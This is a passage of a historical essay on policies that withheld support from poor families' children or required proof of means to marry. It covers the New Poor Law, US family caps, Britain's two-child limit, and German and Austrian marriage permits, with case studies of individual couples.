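After the New Poor Law of 1834, more young children died, and there is no good evidence that couples had fewer children. Malthus had wanted fewer births so that fewer children would die of want. *The New Poor Law and the health of the population* (Green, Geisler Mesevage and colleagues, 2023) found that a 10 percent cut in relief went with a rise of 1.5 to 2 percent in early childhood mortality. The version published under the same title in the *Economic History Review* used data from more than 7,700 rural parishes. It estimates that the cuts raised mortality at ages one to four by 8 to 10 percent and reduced rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4 percent. According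 to King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025), the loss of family allowances was a key factor, especially in the Speenhamland counties.

The Act also contained bastardy clauses, which were closer to Malthus's plan because Parliament meant them to discourage births outside marriage. Magistrates could no longer make a man pay on the mother's word, and she alone was responsible for supporting the child until it was sixteen. If she had to ask for relief, the parish could still seek payment from the father, but only at the quarter sessions, a county court that met four times a year, and only with evidence beyond her word. The parish kept any money it recovered to cover the cost of the child.

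The clauses departed from Malthus's plan, which would have let the state force fathers to pay. They were also less severe towards the child than his plan was, because a destitute mother could still take it into the workhouse.

Supporters of the clauses thought women would be more careful if they could not expect money or a forced marriage, while opponents replied that men would be less careful. Both could have been right, and there is no good test of which effect was larger. Civil registration of births began only in 1837, so no consistent national series of illegitimate births covers the years before and after the change. Nobody measured child poverty in a way that would allow a comparison either.

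The clauses were deeply unpopular and were one of the grievances behind the Rebecca riots of 1839–43 in rural Wales. Parliament reversed the main change in 1844, allowing a mother to apply to local magistrates herself, whether or not she had received relief. The magistrates could order the father to pay her up to 2s 6d a week for most of the child's early years.

### Family caps in the United States

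American states began to withhold support for additional children in the early 1990s, starting with New Jersey. Under a "family cap", a mother who had another child while receiving welfare got no increase in her cash payment. More states adopted caps after Congress reformed welfare in 1996.

The sums were small. A New Jersey mother with two children received $424 a month, and a third child would normally have added $64. Under the cap the payment stayed at $424, which gave a family of four $106 each instead of $122. So the cap made a poor family poorer whenever it failed to prevent a birth. But the family kept its existing payment, and the new child could still get food stamps and public health insurance, whereas Malthus would have left the child with no public support.

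Researchers at Rutgers University evaluated the New Jersey cap by comparing welfare recipients who were subject to it with an exempt control group. They reported fewer births and more abortions among the women under the cap. However, many women in the control group believed the cap applied to them too, so it is hard to know what the comparison measured.

States introduced caps at different times, which let the economist Melissa Kearney estimate their effect on births. Using birth records from 1989 to 1998, she found no evidence that births fell, and could rule out a decline of more than 1 percent among women aged 15 to 34. Most of those women were not on welfare, which would dilute any effect, but she also found no large decline among the groups most likely to be on it. *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?* (Reader, Portes and Patrick, 2022) notes that American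 research shows less evidence of large effects than European research does.

### Britain's two-child limit

In July 2015 the British government announced that it would stop paying the child element of means-tested benefits for third and later children born on or after April 6, 2017. This rule was the most like Malthus's in form, because it depended on the child's date of birth and gave parents 21 months' notice, close to the two years he proposed for illegitimate children. It exempted multiple births, adopted children, children in the care of someone other than their parents, and children conceived without consent.

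The reasoning was similar too. The Treasury wanted families on benefits to face "the same financial choices about having children" as families living on their earnings. An official assessment predicted people might have fewer children as a result, although the government later told a parliamentary committee it was not trying to limit family size.

The limit was far milder than Malthus's plan. An affected family lost around £3,000 a year for each child after the second, but kept its support for the first two. Contact (2026), a British charity for families with disabled children, notes that the limit never applied to Child Benefit, a separate payment, or to the additional money for a disabled child. The child could also still claim benefits as an adult, whereas Malthus's rule would have lasted for life.

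British birth rates were already falling, from 1.9 children per woman in 2011 to 1.65 in 2019, so simply comparing births before and after the limit would have attributed to it a decline that had other causes. Reader and colleagues used records of 3 million births in England and Wales to make three comparisons at once: before and after the limit, low-income families and better-off ones, and third or later children and earlier ones. For example, third births might fall by 8 percent in low-income families and 5 percent in better-off ones, a gap of three points. If the gap for first and second births is one point, something other than the limit must be affecting poorer families of every size, so only the remaining two points count as an effect of the limit.

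In 2022 they estimated that the limit had reduced the chance that a woman in a low-income occupation with two or more children would have another by 0.36 percentage points, or about 5 percent. Occupation is only a rough guide to who claims benefits, so the effect on claimants may have been a little larger. In the journal version, *Does cutting child benefits reduce fertility in larger families?* (2025), they added a comparison of births just before and after the cut-off, and concluded that there had been "little to no decline".

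This was a surprise, because several studies had found that more generous benefits lead to more births. When Britain raised benefits for low-income families in 1999, births among the couples most affected rose about 15 percent, though that estimate is very uncertain. A study of France predicted that a credit of €150 a month per child would raise the birth rate of women with two children by 4.7 percentage points. In Poland, births rose 6 percent nine months after the government announced a new child benefit, according to *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty*. Poorer and richer couples had about the same birth rate before the benefit, but afterwards the rate was substantially higher among poorer couples. Even so, each additional birth cost the Polish state about $389,000, because most of the money went to families who would have had their children anyway.

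In a brief for the Cato Institute, the same researchers suggest that families may respond less to cuts than to increases. Spain's experience counts against this as a general rule. Its government paid parents €2,500 for each birth from 2007 to 2010. *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035*, a review of such policies, reports that fertility rose 4.7 percent while the payment lasted and fell 5.7 percent after the government cancelled it. But the Spanish payment was a single, well-known sum that any parent could get, whereas the British limit affected one part of a complicated benefit, and the researchers think many parents did not know about it. Malthus foresaw this difficulty, so he wanted clergymen to explain his rule in church.

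Better publicity would not have reached everyone, though. Nearly half of the affected households had not been on Universal Credit, the main benefit concerned, when any of their children were born, according to the government's press release *Two-child limit scrapped*. These parents had later lost a job, separated, fallen ill or seen their earnings drop. They had no reason to consider the limit when they decided to have a third child. Malthus's plan would have done the same to the skilled man who fell ill. A cut-off rule can deter only people who expect to need support, but it also withholds support from people who did not expect to need it.

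Since most of the children were born anyway, the main effect was to leave their families with less money. By 2022 the limit affected 450,000 households with 1.4 million children. The Nuffield Foundation's *Two-child limit has done little to reduce birth rates* reported that almost half of all children in families with more than two children were living in poverty at the time. The government estimates that abolishing the limit will lift 450,000 children out of poverty by the last year of the current Parliament, a tenth of the 4.5 million who are poor now. Ministers made that estimate while promoting their own law, but it is plausible given how much money each family had lost.

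There is less evidence on how such a loss affects children as they grow up. The Netherlands once made a smaller cut to child benefit that also depended on date of birth. Population Europe reports that the cut had little effect on children's education or health overall. In less well-off households, however, parents were more likely to fall into poverty, and children were less likely to finish the academic track of secondary school and earned less as adults.

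Parliament abolished the two-child limit in the *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Act 2026*, which became law on March 18, 2026, and took effect across the United Kingdom on April 6. According to the official guidance, *Removal of the Two Child limit* (2026), the child element is now payable for any child a claimant is responsible for, including children born while the limit was in force, whose parents had been told they would get nothing. The employment minister, Diana Johnson, said the limit had held children back "through no fault of their own", the same objection Hazlitt made to Malthus in 1807. Hazlitt also predicted that a government could not keep such a rule once people saw what it did to children, and the British limit lasted nine years.

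## The laws that required proof of means to marry

Marriage permits lasted far longer than Britain's two-child limit. Württemberg enforced the last version of its permit for thirty-seven years, and Tyrol kept its permit for about a century. The permits probably lasted in part because the people councils refused had little political power. The historian Carola Lipp explains in *Das Zwangszölibat der Mittellosen* that in Württemberg only active citizens, who paid taxes, could vote in their community. Below them were residents with limited rights (*Beisitzer*), and then outsiders.

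Couples also needed official permission to marry in Bavaria, Hesse, Hanover and Mecklenburg, among other places. Prussia, the largest German state, had no such general rule, and its poor relief also worked differently. Under a law of 1842, a poor person's claim to relief depended mainly on where he had been living, not on whether a community had accepted him as a member. A Prussian village would therefore have saved little by refusing to let a couple marry if they could go on living there and claim relief anyway.

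### Württemberg and Baden

Württemberg had restricted marriage in the eighteenth century too. Lipp writes that many German states lifted such rules soon after 1800 and restored them after the famine of 1816–17, when the communities that paid for relief demanded it. Guinnane and Ogilvie describe a steadier development, in which the state increasingly formalized and enforced controls that communities had long exercised. Both accounts could be right, because a council that controlled who settled could obstruct a marriage even when the state required no permit.

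Württemberg's marriage restrictions of 1833 were part of a statute on community membership, the *Revidirtes Gesetz über das Gemeinde-, Bürger- und Beisitz-Recht im Königreich Württemberg*. A couple had to prove that they had a sufficient livelihood (*Nahrungsstand*), and Lipp explains that only an independent trade, a farm, or a certain amount of money or capital counted. A factory worker with good wages but no savings therefore failed the test. Councillors thought wage work too risky to support a family, since an employer could dismiss a worker at any time.

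Men also had to be at least 25, although wealthier citizens could get a dispensation to marry younger.

Councils judged character as well as means. They could refuse people who managed their money badly or led what officials considered a dissolute or extravagant life. Factory workers did poorly on this test too, because they had more cash than servants or journeymen and councillors suspected them of a taste for luxury. Most servants and journeymen also lived in their employer's house, where someone could supervise them.

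The local council made the decision, and a couple could appeal to the authority above it. Appeals could succeed, but in one case Lipp describes, the couple got their permit only two years after the bride first applied.

A worker could not easily get around his home council by joining the community where he worked. In the middle of the century, citizenship in the industrial town of Esslingen cost 1,000 to 1,500 gulden, and even a smaller place charged 600. Workers who had moved to Esslingen earned 180 to 250 gulden a year, so the fee there came to between four and eight years' wages. Each child added a tenth to the fee, so a man with two children paid 1,200 gulden where a childless man paid 1,000. A worker could also become a member by marrying a local woman, but he needed a permit to marry her.

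Pastors performed the weddings and needed to see the permit first, so a couple who were refused one usually stayed unmarried rather than entering an invalid marriage. Living together anyway was a crime that could mean several months in prison, and sex outside marriage carried fines and short jail terms.

Württemberg tightened its marriage rules in 1852, began to relax them in 1862, and abolished the guilds in 1864. Becoming a guild master had been one of the main ways to prove an independent livelihood. Once anyone could set up in a trade, having one was much weaker evidence that a man could support a family. Workers' associations were still petitioning the king against the remaining restrictions in January 1865.

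Baden, Württemberg's neighbour to the west, had similar institutions and also required a permit to marry. Guinnane and Ogilvie date the end of this requirement to the 1860s. The federal law that lifted Württemberg's marriage restrictions in 1871 also applied in Baden, so any that remained there ended by then.

### Bavaria

Bavaria at first encouraged marriage and later restricted it. An ordinance of 1808 was meant to encourage marriages in the countryside. The law of 1825 then tied marriage to the right to settle, which a man could gain through land, a trade licence, a public post or some other secure income. That income could include wages, so Bavaria's law was at first more open to workers than Württemberg's law of 1833.

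In 1834 Bavaria gave communities a veto over applicants to marry who relied on wages, and higher officials could not overrule it. A community's objection to a landowner or licensed craftsman was not final. The Palatinate, Bavaria's territory west of the Rhine, had kept French civil law and required no marriage permit.

A law of April 1868 replaced the veto with a list of grounds on which a community could object, such as recent poor relief or certain criminal convictions. A labourer no longer had to persuade the community that he could support a family. Instead, the community had to show that one of the listed objections applied to him. A man still needed a certificate from the district authorities that nothing stood in the way of his marriage.

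The certificate remained in law until 1916. By the start of the twentieth century, a marriage made without one was valid, but the wife and children did not gain a settlement right in the husband's community, so the wife's community remained responsible for them. This penalty matched the law's financial purpose more closely than a ban did.

### Austria and Tyrol

In Austria, manorial lords had held the power to grant the marriage permit. Maria Theresa abolished the requirement for their consent in 1765, but Langer-Ostrawsky and Lanzinger (2021), in *Ehe, Familie und Verwandtschaft*, report that this changed little in Lower Austria, the province around Vienna, where a lord's subjects still needed his permission to marry until 1848. This was probably a formality for people who held a house or farm, but it was a real obstacle for those without property or a steady income, such as servants, day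 labourers and factory workers. Austria's civil code of 1811 likewise treated "lack of necessary income" as a lawful reason to refuse consent to a marriage.

Some groups did not need a permit. *Eheangelegenheiten und Matrikenführung*, a chapter of a report by the city of Vienna, cites a decree of January 26, 1815, that listed these groups. Everyone else had to apply, and the city received 4,889 applications in 1867.

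When the lords lost their powers in 1848, state officials in Lower Austria took over issuing marriage permits. District courts issued them at first, and district offices that combined administration and justice took over in the 1850s. From 1850 these officials had to take into account a statement from the man's home community. Some communities seem to have issued permits themselves, since on one surviving form from June 1851 a village grants a farmer permission to marry. But in principle the community advised and the state decided, the reverse of the arrangement in Tyrol.

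The court decree of 1820 for Tyrol and Vorarlberg let the community decide first whether a man could marry. The historian Elisabeth Mantl describes the appeals in *Heiratsverhalten und "Familienpolitik" in Tirol (1820-1920)*. A man whom the community refused could appeal to the district office and, if he lost there, to the governor's office. If the district office approved the marriage, the community could appeal to the governor's office.

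Before the governor's office made a final decision, officials recorded the applicant's occupation, rank, income, property, any poor relief, moral conduct and reputation, and whether the job came with a pension. In a later article, Mantl notes that some applicants also had to bring a certificate from their employer that the job was long-term. A steady wage could therefore count as means in Tyrol, unlike under Württemberg's law, though the worker depended on an employer to vouch for it.

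Some Austrians evaded the permit requirement by marrying abroad. In 1820 the town of Maissau in Lower Austria refused a permit to a blind man without property. The provincial government allowed his marriage, but the town appealed to the court chancellery in Vienna and won. He and his bride then married in Breslau, in Prussia. Langer-Ostrawsky and Lanzinger report that when the couple came home, the authorities required them to make up for the missing banns but left the marriage valid.

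Tyrolean couples who were refused permission to marry went to Rome, and in the 1830s so many arrived destitute that the Austrian ambassador complained. The provincial government in Innsbruck responded by telling local courts to impose no restrictions beyond those in the decree, which suggests that some courts had been stricter than the law allowed.

### What supporters said the permit was for

Communities wanted to spend less on relief, but politicians defended the marriage permit on broader grounds. Mantl found that politicians in Tyrol and Vorarlberg blamed overpopulation and poverty on a rise in lower-class marriages since industrialization began. If they were right, refusing permits would reduce poverty as well as protect a village from the cost of relief.

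Mantl doubts the councillors' account. She found that the restrictions had the most effect where people already married late and seldom, and that new wage-earners were themselves delaying or giving up marriage for material reasons. In her view, the permit's main effect was to keep marriage unequal and preserve the existing social order. Councillors could still have sincerely believed in the threat of overpopulation while also protecting their own position, but the evidence weakens their claim that a surge of imprudent marriages had made the law necessary.

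According to Mantl, Malthus's ideas supported the Tyrolean policy at a crucial moment but were not its basis. His followers there used his fear of overpopulation to defend a measure he had rejected. They were not necessarily inconsistent, since his case for leaving marriage free depended on ending public relief.

The jurist Robert von Mohl was known for the idea of the *Rechtsstaat*, a state bound by law, but he also argued for marriage restrictions in Württemberg. He thought the state could require proof of a livelihood before marriage to limit overpopulation, and he saw this as an ordinary part of good administration. His position was common among educated liberals at the time. Lipp points out that they demanded freedom from the old feudal order while restricting the freedom of the lower classes, because they thought only a man with property and economic independence could be a responsible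 citizen.

After the revolution of 1848, supporters of the marriage restrictions relied more on moral arguments. Newspapers complained that births outside marriage were creating a class of people who grew up without property, education or a sense of home. The Inner Mission, a Protestant reform movement, wanted the state to tighten the marriage restrictions, impose stricter penalties for sex outside marriage, and regulate dances and church fairs. The laws and decrees of 1852 included many of the measures it wanted.

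The moral argument had a weakness. If a council refused to marry a couple already living together, their next child would be illegitimate because of the refusal. Stricter punishment could prevent such births only if it kept the couple apart.

### Liberal objections and the position of the Church

Robert von Mohl's brother Moritz, a democratic member of Württemberg's parliament, argued in March 1853 that freedom to marry, settle and take up a trade would reduce illegitimate births more effectively than any prohibition. He said that where it was easier to earn a living, there would be fewer poor people and morality would improve by itself. Robert also saw poverty as a problem, but he wanted to address it by limiting the number of poor families.

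In their petition of 1865, the workers' associations argued that the restrictions violated workers' natural right to marry and prevented them from becoming equal citizens. A richer council or a more generous test of means would not have answered this objection, because a council would still have decided whether a worker could marry.

The economist Karl Braun attacked the marriage permit as uneconomic, unlawful and immoral in an essay of the late 1860s on what he called "forced celibacy for those without means". He mocked the councils for seeing every poor bride and groom as future inmates of the poorhouse. This was a little unfair, since the communities really were liable for supporting their poor. His stronger point was that tying workers to their home villages makes little economic sense when industry needs them elsewhere.

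When the Austrian government considered changing the marriage permit in 1852, the governors of Bohemia and Lombardy opposed restricting marriage in this way, while the governor of Lower Austria thought the permit necessary and useful. During the debate on abolition in 1864, Leopold Mende, a lawyer and deputy from Lower Austria, proposed abolishing the general permit but letting a community object to a particular marriage on moral or economic grounds. Austria did not adopt his proposal, but Bavaria adopted a similar system four years later. Opponents of the permit also complained that couples had to pay for petitions, certificates and official stamps to prove they had the means to marry, which was an added expense for the poor.

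The Catholic Church objected for a different reason. Canon law lists impediments to marriage, such as close kinship, and poverty is not one of them. Mantl writes that the Church therefore refused to take part in the legal control of marriage until the late eighteenth century, but that a consensus in favour of control then developed. So by the nineteenth century, couples in Tyrol whom councils refused could not rely on the clergy for support.

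Austria after 1855 is a good test of how much canon law protected the poor. That year, a concordat (a treaty between the state and the Church) restored Church control over marriage law, as Sumnall (2020) explains in *The Social and Legal Reception of Illegitimate Births in the Gurk Valley*. A separate marriage law for Catholics followed in October 1856 and lasted until May 1868, but the permit stayed in force throughout. The Church could decide whether a marriage was valid, but the state still decided whether the wedding could take place, so a couple with no impediment under canon law could still be unable to marry.

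### How the permits ended

Repeal in most of Germany came from outside the communities, largely from Prussia. After its victory over Austria in 1866, Prussia led the states north of the river Main into the North German Confederation, which could make law for all its members. The Confederation's Freedom of Movement Act (*Gesetz zur Freizügigkeit*) of November 1, 1867, let a community turn away newcomers only if it could prove they were unable to support themselves and their families, according to German History in Documents and Images, which reproduces the act. The act removed most of the communities' power over settlement six months before they lost their power over marriage.

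The Act that abolished the marriage permit followed on May 4, 1868. The Bundes-Gesetzblatt des Norddeutschen Bundes published it as the *Gesetz über die Aufhebung der polizeilichen Beschränkungen der Eheschließung*. Citizens of the Confederation no longer needed to belong to a community to marry or set up house, and they no longer needed the approval of a community, a manorial lord, a poor-relief association or any other authority. Officials could no longer stop a marriage because the couple lacked a home, property or sufficient income, or because of past punishment, a bad reputation, earlier poor relief or fear of future poverty.

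The Act also removed less obvious restrictions on marriage. Communities could no longer charge a fee for a bride from another place. States could no longer require people to be older than the normal age of majority to marry, as Württemberg had for men. The Act ended special restrictions on marriages between Jews and on marriages of people in particular civilian occupations. Pastors and registrars who had needed to see an official certificate could now ask for one only if it concerned another legal requirement.

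Under the Act, which took effect on July 1, 1868, soldiers, officials, clergy and teachers could still need their superiors' consent to marry.

Another federal law, passed in 1870, addressed the reason communities had wanted the permit by basing the right to poor relief on residence, much as Prussia had done. A person who had lived in a new place for two years could claim support there, so a home village no longer had to expect that a couple who left for the city would come back decades later with a family to support. This made free marriage easier for communities to accept, but the places where workers settled had to support more of them.

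Württemberg and Baden came under the marriage Act when they joined the new German state. Guinnane and Ogilvie date the end of Württemberg's permit to 1870, and Lipp dates it to 1871, probably because Württemberg signed the treaty of accession in November 1870 but the Act applied there from January 1, 1871. By then some Württemberg officials had moved towards Moritz Mohl's view. In January 1864 the interior ministry had written of guiding natural urges into "the healthy path of family life".

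Bavaria kept its restrictions after 1871, although Lipp also includes it among the states where they ended that year. When it joined the empire, it negotiated an exception that let it keep its own law on settlement and marriage, and therefore its certificate. It gave up both in 1916, when it adopted the imperial system of relief based on residence. Bavarian communities thus kept a say over marriage for as long as their duty to support a poor person depended on that person's right of settlement.

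In Austria the permit ended during a wider round of liberal reforms. In May 1868 parliament repealed the marriage law for Catholics and returned their marriage cases to the civil courts. A provincial law of September 20, 1868, then abolished the permit in Lower Austria, according to *Eheangelegenheiten und Matrikenführung*. The state again kept control over the marriages of men it needed for the army. Under the army law of December 1868, men still liable for conscription needed special permission to marry, unless the recruiting board had found them permanently unfit or released them.

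Historians disagree about how complete the Austrian repeal was. Sumnall gives 1868 as the date for all of Austria, which is right for Carinthia, the province she studied. Langer-Ostrawsky and Lanzinger say that the permit survived in Salzburg, Tyrol and Vorarlberg. A provincial law ended the permit in Lower Austria, so politicians in another province could keep theirs by not passing such a law.

Mantl dates the end of Tyrol's marriage permit to 1921 and cites the provincial parliament's records for that year, so her date seems the most reliable. Her earlier article is less accurate about Tyrol's neighbours. In it she wrote that the south German states had all abolished their restrictions by the late 1860s, and that Tyrol was therefore almost unique in Europe. Württemberg required a permit until 1871, and a Bavarian groom still needed a certificate during the First World War. Tyrol's permit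 does stand out because couples without property still had to persuade their community that they could afford to marry, while Bavarian communities after 1868 could object only on listed grounds.

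## How local councils decided who could marry

To apply for a marriage permit, a couple petitioned the council of the village or town where one of them had a settlement right. In December 1858 Magdalene Schneider, a pregnant maidservant, asked the council of Kiebingen in Württemberg to let her marry Wendelin Raidt, a mason from the neighbouring village of Bühl, but the council refused. The couple had long been engaged. She had no property, and he had 95 gulden in cash and land worth 100 gulden.

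Lipp reports that six months later Schneider gave birth to a daughter and received a two-day jail sentence for having a child outside marriage. The couple applied to Raidt's village, which also refused. They then appealed to the authority above the councils and won, two years after the first petition. By then they had a second child. The officials who heard the appeal would not have to pay if the family became poor, which probably mattered more than any extra money Raidt may have saved in those two years.

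### Petitions and appeals in Tyrol

In Tyrol, the governor's files on marriage permits survive complete from 1860 to 1920, which Mantl calls extraordinarily rare. She studied 1,692 appeals that reached the governor's office between 1860 and 1870, and about 2,000 petitions that the town councils of Hall, Kitzbühel and Brixen approved or rejected between 1830 and 1900.

The appeals are better evidence of how officials argued than of how often councils were wrong. Couples normally reached the governor's office after both the council and the district office had turned them down, so only those who were persistent and could afford the paperwork appear in these cases.

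When a couple appealed, the council had to justify its refusal to the governor's office. Even if the councillors simply disliked the man, they had good reason to write about income and conduct, which the governor's officials would investigate.

Wage work counted against applicants, and Mantl thinks the official distrust of jobs in industry and commerce made poorer people warier of taking them. Coming from elsewhere also counted against applicants. The council of Esslingen, in Württemberg, would not let a stonecutter named Jacob Gerber marry the mother of his children, because he was not a native and had no property.

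Waiting did not always help a man get permission to marry. Where men can improve their chances by saving, they are often much older than their brides. Guinnane and Ogilvie found that in three Württemberg communities, brides and grooms marrying for the first time were usually close in age. They suggest that councils considered things a man could not change by getting older, such as whether he was in line to become a guild master. This evidence is indirect, and some couples did get their permit by saving for years.

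### What it cost to support a family

To estimate how much a family had to earn, Mantl followed the historian Diedrich Saalfeld in assuming that a family of five needed an income worth eight to ten kilos of rye a day. This is more rye than five people would eat, because the income also had to cover rent, clothing, fuel and everything else they had to buy.

At Innsbruck market prices in the 1860s, that much rye cost 90 to 100 Kreuzer. An Austrian gulden was worth 100 Kreuzer by then, so the family needed about 330 to 365 gulden a year. A man who found work on 300 days a year would have had to earn 110 to 122 Kreuzer a day.

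The wages of workers who had moved to Esslingen show how demanding this was. They earned 180 to 250 South German gulden a year. At the official rate of seven South German gulden to six Austrian, that comes to about 42 to 59 Austrian Kreuzer for every day of the year, so one wage covered between two-fifths and two-thirds of what Mantl's family needed. The comparison is rough because food prices in Esslingen and Innsbruck differed. For journeymen and servants, money wages also leave out the free lodging their employers provided, but they would have lost that if they married and set up house.

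Two people earning Esslingen wages would together have made 84 to 118 Kreuzer a day, which is close to Mantl's figure. A newly married couple had fewer than five people to feed, unless they already had children. Many couples who looked too poor could therefore probably have managed until the wife stopped earning or the third child arrived. English parishes had often started paying child allowances at about the same point.

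If the price of rye rose by half after a bad harvest, the family would need 135 to 150 Kreuzer a day, and a man who had earned enough when he married would no longer do so. Councils did not apply Mantl's measure, which is a historian's tool, but any council that tried to judge a couple's future from their present income faced the same problem.

### Couples missing from the refusal figures

If councils had held every applicant to this standard, they would have refused most wage workers. Yet Lipp, drawing on Klaus-Jürgen Matz's study of the south German restrictions, writes that refusals prevented only about 6 to 8 percent of marriages in Württemberg. Either councils accepted much less, or many poor couples never applied. In 1861 a liberal official suspected the latter. He thought some people who wanted to marry did not dare to petition the council, and that the law had therefore prevented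 more marriages than councils had refused.

Suppose 100 couples in a district want to marry, but 20 of them don't apply because they expect a refusal. The council refuses eight of the 80 who apply, and three of those eight succeed on appeal or at a second attempt. The final refusal rate is about 6 percent (five of 80), but 25 of the 100 couples are still unmarried. A strict council can even have a lower refusal rate than a lenient one if its strictness deters poor couples from applying.

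However, some couples who never applied for a permit did not fear the council and would have waited anyway. In *Heiratsalter und Ehehindernisse in Stuttgart-Feuerbach im 19. und frühen 20. Jahrhundert*, Müller found that people in a wine-growing village near Stuttgart married later and later between 1807 and 1832 because times were hard, although no legal restrictions were in force.

When a couple applied more than once, Mantl counted only the final decision. This avoids counting the same couple several times but hides how long they waited. By this method, Schneider and Raidt would count as one approval. Another Württemberg couple, described by the jurist Friedrich Thudichum, would count as one refusal, although the authorities refused them several times between 1850 and 1865 and they had five children together.

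Other couples emigrated. Antonia Wittel, a tailor's daughter from Kiebingen, went to America with her fiancé and the youngest of her three children because she could not get permission to marry at home. The village paid for the journey, glad to see her go because she might have ended up in the poorhouse. Guinnane and Ogilvie found that among people who died after the age of 50 in the three communities they studied, a larger share of the men than of the women had been married. Their explanation is that men who could not marry were more likely to leave than women who could not.

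Even people who stayed in the region are hard to trace. In Kitzbühel, fewer than a tenth of those who married in the town also appear among the applicants for permission, because people moved around so much. Dividing a council's refusals by the number of local weddings would therefore mix two largely different groups.

### Leonhard Büttner and Margaretha Weiss

Leonhard Büttner and Margaretha Weiss, who lived near Ansbach in northern Bavaria, waited about ten years for permission to marry. *Without Land, Occupation, Rights, or Marriage Privilege* (Bittner 2012) reconstructs their case from court, council and church records. Büttner was the third son of a landless weaver whose family had to move about every five years, because villages evicted poor tenants before they could gain the right to settle. He became a day labourer and lodged with the farmers he worked for. Weiss had the right to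 settle in the hamlet of Neudorf, where her father had the smallest farm. A court had declared her father insane in 1807, which damaged her marriage prospects. The couple's first son was born in 1812.

In May 1816, with a second child due within weeks, Büttner asked the royal district court in Ansbach for permission to marry. He did not need a council's consent, because the king had transferred such decisions from the villages to new district judges. He had saved 50 gulden, about a labourer's annual pay. But the judge wanted to know whether he had dodged military service. Büttner said the recruiting officer had laughed at him and sent him home for being too short. The court spent more than a year and a half on this question. Soon after it finished, the crown let the councils decide on marriages again, subject to a judge's veto.

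In the summer of 1820 Weiss received a dowry of almost 160 gulden. With the couple's savings, this met the requirement of 200 gulden, or four years of a labourer's pay. The pastor, Friedrich August Dubois, wrote to the court in their support without telling the rest of the council of Schalkhausen, which was responsible for Neudorf. When the other members found out, they wrote to the court to object that the couple were living in sin and that Büttner belonged in Hennenbach, the village where he was born.

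The court told the couple to marry or it would separate them. Büttner asked to settle in Hennenbach, and the judge agreed on condition that its council did too. The council replied that Neudorf had put up with him for years and should keep him. It would take Büttner if it had no choice, but "for his mistress and the children we will not take responsibility". For five months, Hennenbach and Neudorf each tried to make the other accept the family.

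Weiss was now pregnant for the third time. Bittner thinks that women from the village drove her out, and that she took refuge in an illegally built hut outside the village boundary. On October 6, 1821, the Schalkhausen council changed its mind. It told the court that the couple were healthy and hard-working, could probably support themselves, and could live in Neudorf. They married on December 9, ten days before their third child was born.

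In its letter, the council mentioned that Weiss had 175 gulden. The council had opposed the marriage when the couple had the required 200 gulden and approved it when her money alone no longer reached that sum, so the means test did not decide the case either time.

The council's records give no reason for the change. Bittner believes that Dubois persuaded the other members, that they did not want to be responsible for a homeless woman and her children in winter, and that they may have taken bribes. The evidence for bribery is weak. Weiss had less money than in February, but she was pregnant and out of work with two small children, so she had other reasons to spend her savings.

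### Deciding on marriages and paying for the poor

The council that decided whether Büttner could marry would also have to support his family if he couldn't provide for them. Guinnane and Ogilvie describe the power to forbid marriages in Württemberg as a right of the state, which delegated it to the communities. This left the decision to the people who had the most to lose if they approved a marriage. Councillors knew the applicants well, but had little reason to consider how a refusal would harm the couple.

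A new household could leave its neighbours worse off even if it never asked for relief. In the villages around Ansbach, residents could gather firewood, keep animals, use the common and grow vegetables in the village garden. Each additional household with these rights left less for the others. Büttner's family had once owned a cottage without these rights, and had to sell it after two years.

Private quarrels could also influence a council. Weiss's brother had offered the couple a corner of his land for a cottage. The brother's wife did not think the farm could feed two families, and she was embarrassed that the wives of more prominent farmers complained about the unmarried couple. Her father told the council about the pastor's letter and said he wanted neither the wedding nor the cottage.

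A council could also shift the cost of refusing a marriage onto another community. Lipp writes that the larger towns in Württemberg expelled poor unmarried women who came from elsewhere as soon as they became pregnant, so that their home communities would have to look after them. These expulsions saved the towns money but did not necessarily reduce the total cost of relief.

Appeals only partly corrected this bias. District officials did not pay for relief, so they could approve a marriage and leave the village to pay for any relief the couple needed. This is presumably why Tyrol let communities as well as couples appeal. Neither the council nor the district official had to weigh all the costs of the decision.

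### Protecting relief funds or protecting privilege

Part of Mantl's case that the permit mainly preserved inequality concerns inheritance. Historians had expected people to marry earlier and more often where parents divided their land among all their children than where one child took the whole farm, but in Tyrol people married equally late and equally rarely under both systems. Mantl instead stresses the interests of better-off families, who built up property before passing it on and planned their children's marriages so that the next generation would keep its position and be able to marry too. These plans gave them a reason to limit the number of households, apart from the cost of relief.

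Her finding that the restrictions had the most effect where people already married late and seldom is harder to interpret. Councils in those places may have been discouraging poor couples from marrying long before the decree of 1820, which would mean the councils had partly caused the late marriages. The pattern is also better evidence of the restrictions' effects than of the councillors' intentions.

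There is good evidence that councillors did worry about relief. Kiebingen paid for Wittel's passage to America, which it would hardly have done otherwise. Hennenbach was willing to take Büttner, who could work, but not the woman and children, who might need support. If the council had only despised day labourers, it would have had no reason to make that distinction.

Schalkhausen's behaviour also makes some financial sense. Refusing the marriage cost the council nothing while Büttner, who did not belong to the village, supported Weiss and the children. Once the court threatened to separate the couple, the village risked having to support Weiss and the three children without Büttner's wages, and the council gave in within months. *Culture, Community, and Class in the Bavarian Marriage Process, 1789-1849*, another study of the couple, concludes that a tradition of hatred mattered more than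 economic concerns, but the timing suggests that the study understates the role of money.

Hostility better explains some of the later disputes. In 1830, after nine years as a lawful resident, Büttner had another long fight with the council before he could build a cottage. His second marriage, in the early 1840s, also required an appeal to the district court, though this time the bride had illegitimate children whom the village might have had to support.

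The two motives are hard to separate because the people councillors looked down on were usually also the most likely to need relief. Cases in which a marriage would probably have saved the community money are the most useful for telling them apart. Innichen let two men become citizens at a reduced fee when they married local women with illegitimate children. Schalkhausen resisted a similar marriage until it had almost no choice. Councils cared about relief costs, but some would risk higher costs to keep out a man they did not want.

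Some villages may also have limited the number of marriages in each family. After Büttner died in 1849, the village of Schalkhausen let his eldest son marry and take over his father's place there. Bittner believes the village would probably never have given the second son a marriage permit. That son and his two younger brothers emigrated to America.

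## What the permits did to marriages and births

The best evidence of what marriage permits did comes from the years after governments abolished them. Weddings should have become more common and births outside marriage rarer if councils had been preventing marriages, but little should have changed if the permit had been a formality.

### States with and without permits

The demographer John Knodel applied this approach to Germany as a whole in *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* (1967). He compared states that had restricted marriage until the federal repeal with states whose marriage laws were already liberal. Marriage law did not change in the liberal states over the same years, so they give some idea of what would have happened in the other states without the repeal.

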